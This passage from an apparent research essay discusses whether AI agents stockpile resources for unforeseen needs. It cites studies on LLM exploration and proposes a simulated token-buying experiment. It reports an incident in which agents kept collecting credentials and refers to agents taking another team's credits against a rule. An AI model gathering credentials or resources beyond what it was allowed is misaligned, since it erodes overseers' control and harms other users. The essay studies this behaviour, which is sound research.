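But the agents also gave up options. Some risked their own tasks on experiments that could benefit only the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for such an experiment after others urged it to. It reasoned that its chance of a good score might already be close to zero. By that estimate, its remaining budget was worth little to it, so giving it up is compatible with premise 4 of the argument for flexibility. Another agent called off a risky experiment because it thought the risk to its own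 task outweighed what it could learn.

The incident had no comparison group, so it can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by giving similar agents solvable tasks in a sealed simulation, telling some of them exactly how the scorer worked, and preventing some from communicating. If agents kept collecting credentials after learning how the scorer worked and how to solve their tasks, trying to complete the task would no longer explain their behavior, but habit or general preparation still could.

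### Agents that settle too early

In simple experiments, language models often settle on one choice before looking around enough. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, and explored too little even when information was valuable. We might expect more exploration from agents that prepared for unknown opportunities in general.

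*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested agents that delegated work to one of two partners over 50 rounds. In 30 repetitions, the agents tended to pick one partner within the first few rounds and stay with it, and that partner was often the worse one. The agents knew about both partners, so the results concern ordinary uncertainty rather than unawareness. They are still evidence against the idea that language models keep their options open in every setting.

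*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents build reserves, because its agents manage a simulated company's money through good and bad periods. Human experts did far better than the models. Most models failed to plan consistently over the long run, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B kept raising funds and survived the bad period. The test measures how well agents manage money, but doesn't show whether past surprises make them save more.

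### A reserve with no known use

None of the experiments described here isolates that effect. A researcher could do so by letting an agent give something up to get a reserve with no known use, and varying only how often new actions had appeared before.

Suppose an agent runs a simulated workshop and tries to earn points. In each of 18 rounds, it receives a tool of a familiar or new kind. It sees 5 kinds of tool in one version and 15 in the other. The agent needs a token the first time it uses each new kind, and tokens have been free so far. The researcher adjusts the other rewards so that the agent has the same number of points after round 18 in both versions.

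Before round 19, the agent can buy a token that expires at the end of the round. Every tool it knows works without a token, but if a new kind of tool turns up, having one gains the agent 10 points on average. Under the two-parameter rule for estimating novelty, with θ = 2 and α = 0.2, the chance of a new kind is 15% in the first version, where the agent has seen 5 kinds, and 25% in the second, where it has seen 15. The token is therefore worth 1.5 points in the first version and 2.5 in the second, so at a price of 2 points the agent should buy it only in the second.

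An agent might estimate the chances differently, so the researcher should vary the price and compare how much agents will pay in the two versions. The explanations lead to different predictions:

- An agent that acquires only what its known tools require won't buy a token in either version.
- Unclear instructions may lead to some purchases, but about equally many in both versions, because the instructions are the same.
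- A fixed habit of stockpiling also leads to equal purchases.
- An agent that prepares for unknown needs will pay more after seeing 15 kinds.

Seeing many new tools might prompt an agent to buy tokens out of habit, which would look like preparation. A third version could check for this by showing the agent 15 kinds of tool that never needed a token. An agent that buys tokens because it expects to use them should buy few here, while one that only reacts to novelty should buy as many as before.

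A fourth version would show the agent a catalogue of every tool that might appear and keep the same chance of a new kind appearing in round 19. The agent would then be uncertain but not unaware. If it paid the same for a token with and without the catalogue, it would be treating unknown tools like any other risk. If it paid only with the catalogue, it would be preparing only for surprises it could list.

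The researcher would need to fix the design before seeing the results. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no rule-breaking in their first settings and had to revise them. They warn that if a researcher revises one version until the behaviour appears and then compares it with a new version, the behaviour may be rarer in the new version by chance alone. They reduced this problem by testing their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

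Even a clear result would show only that an agent keeps a reserve when surprises are common. To test for resource control, the researcher would have to use tokens that belong to another user who needs them, and include a rule against taking them, as with the other team's credits in the cloud task. The researcher could then see whether more frequent surprises also make an agent more willing to take them.
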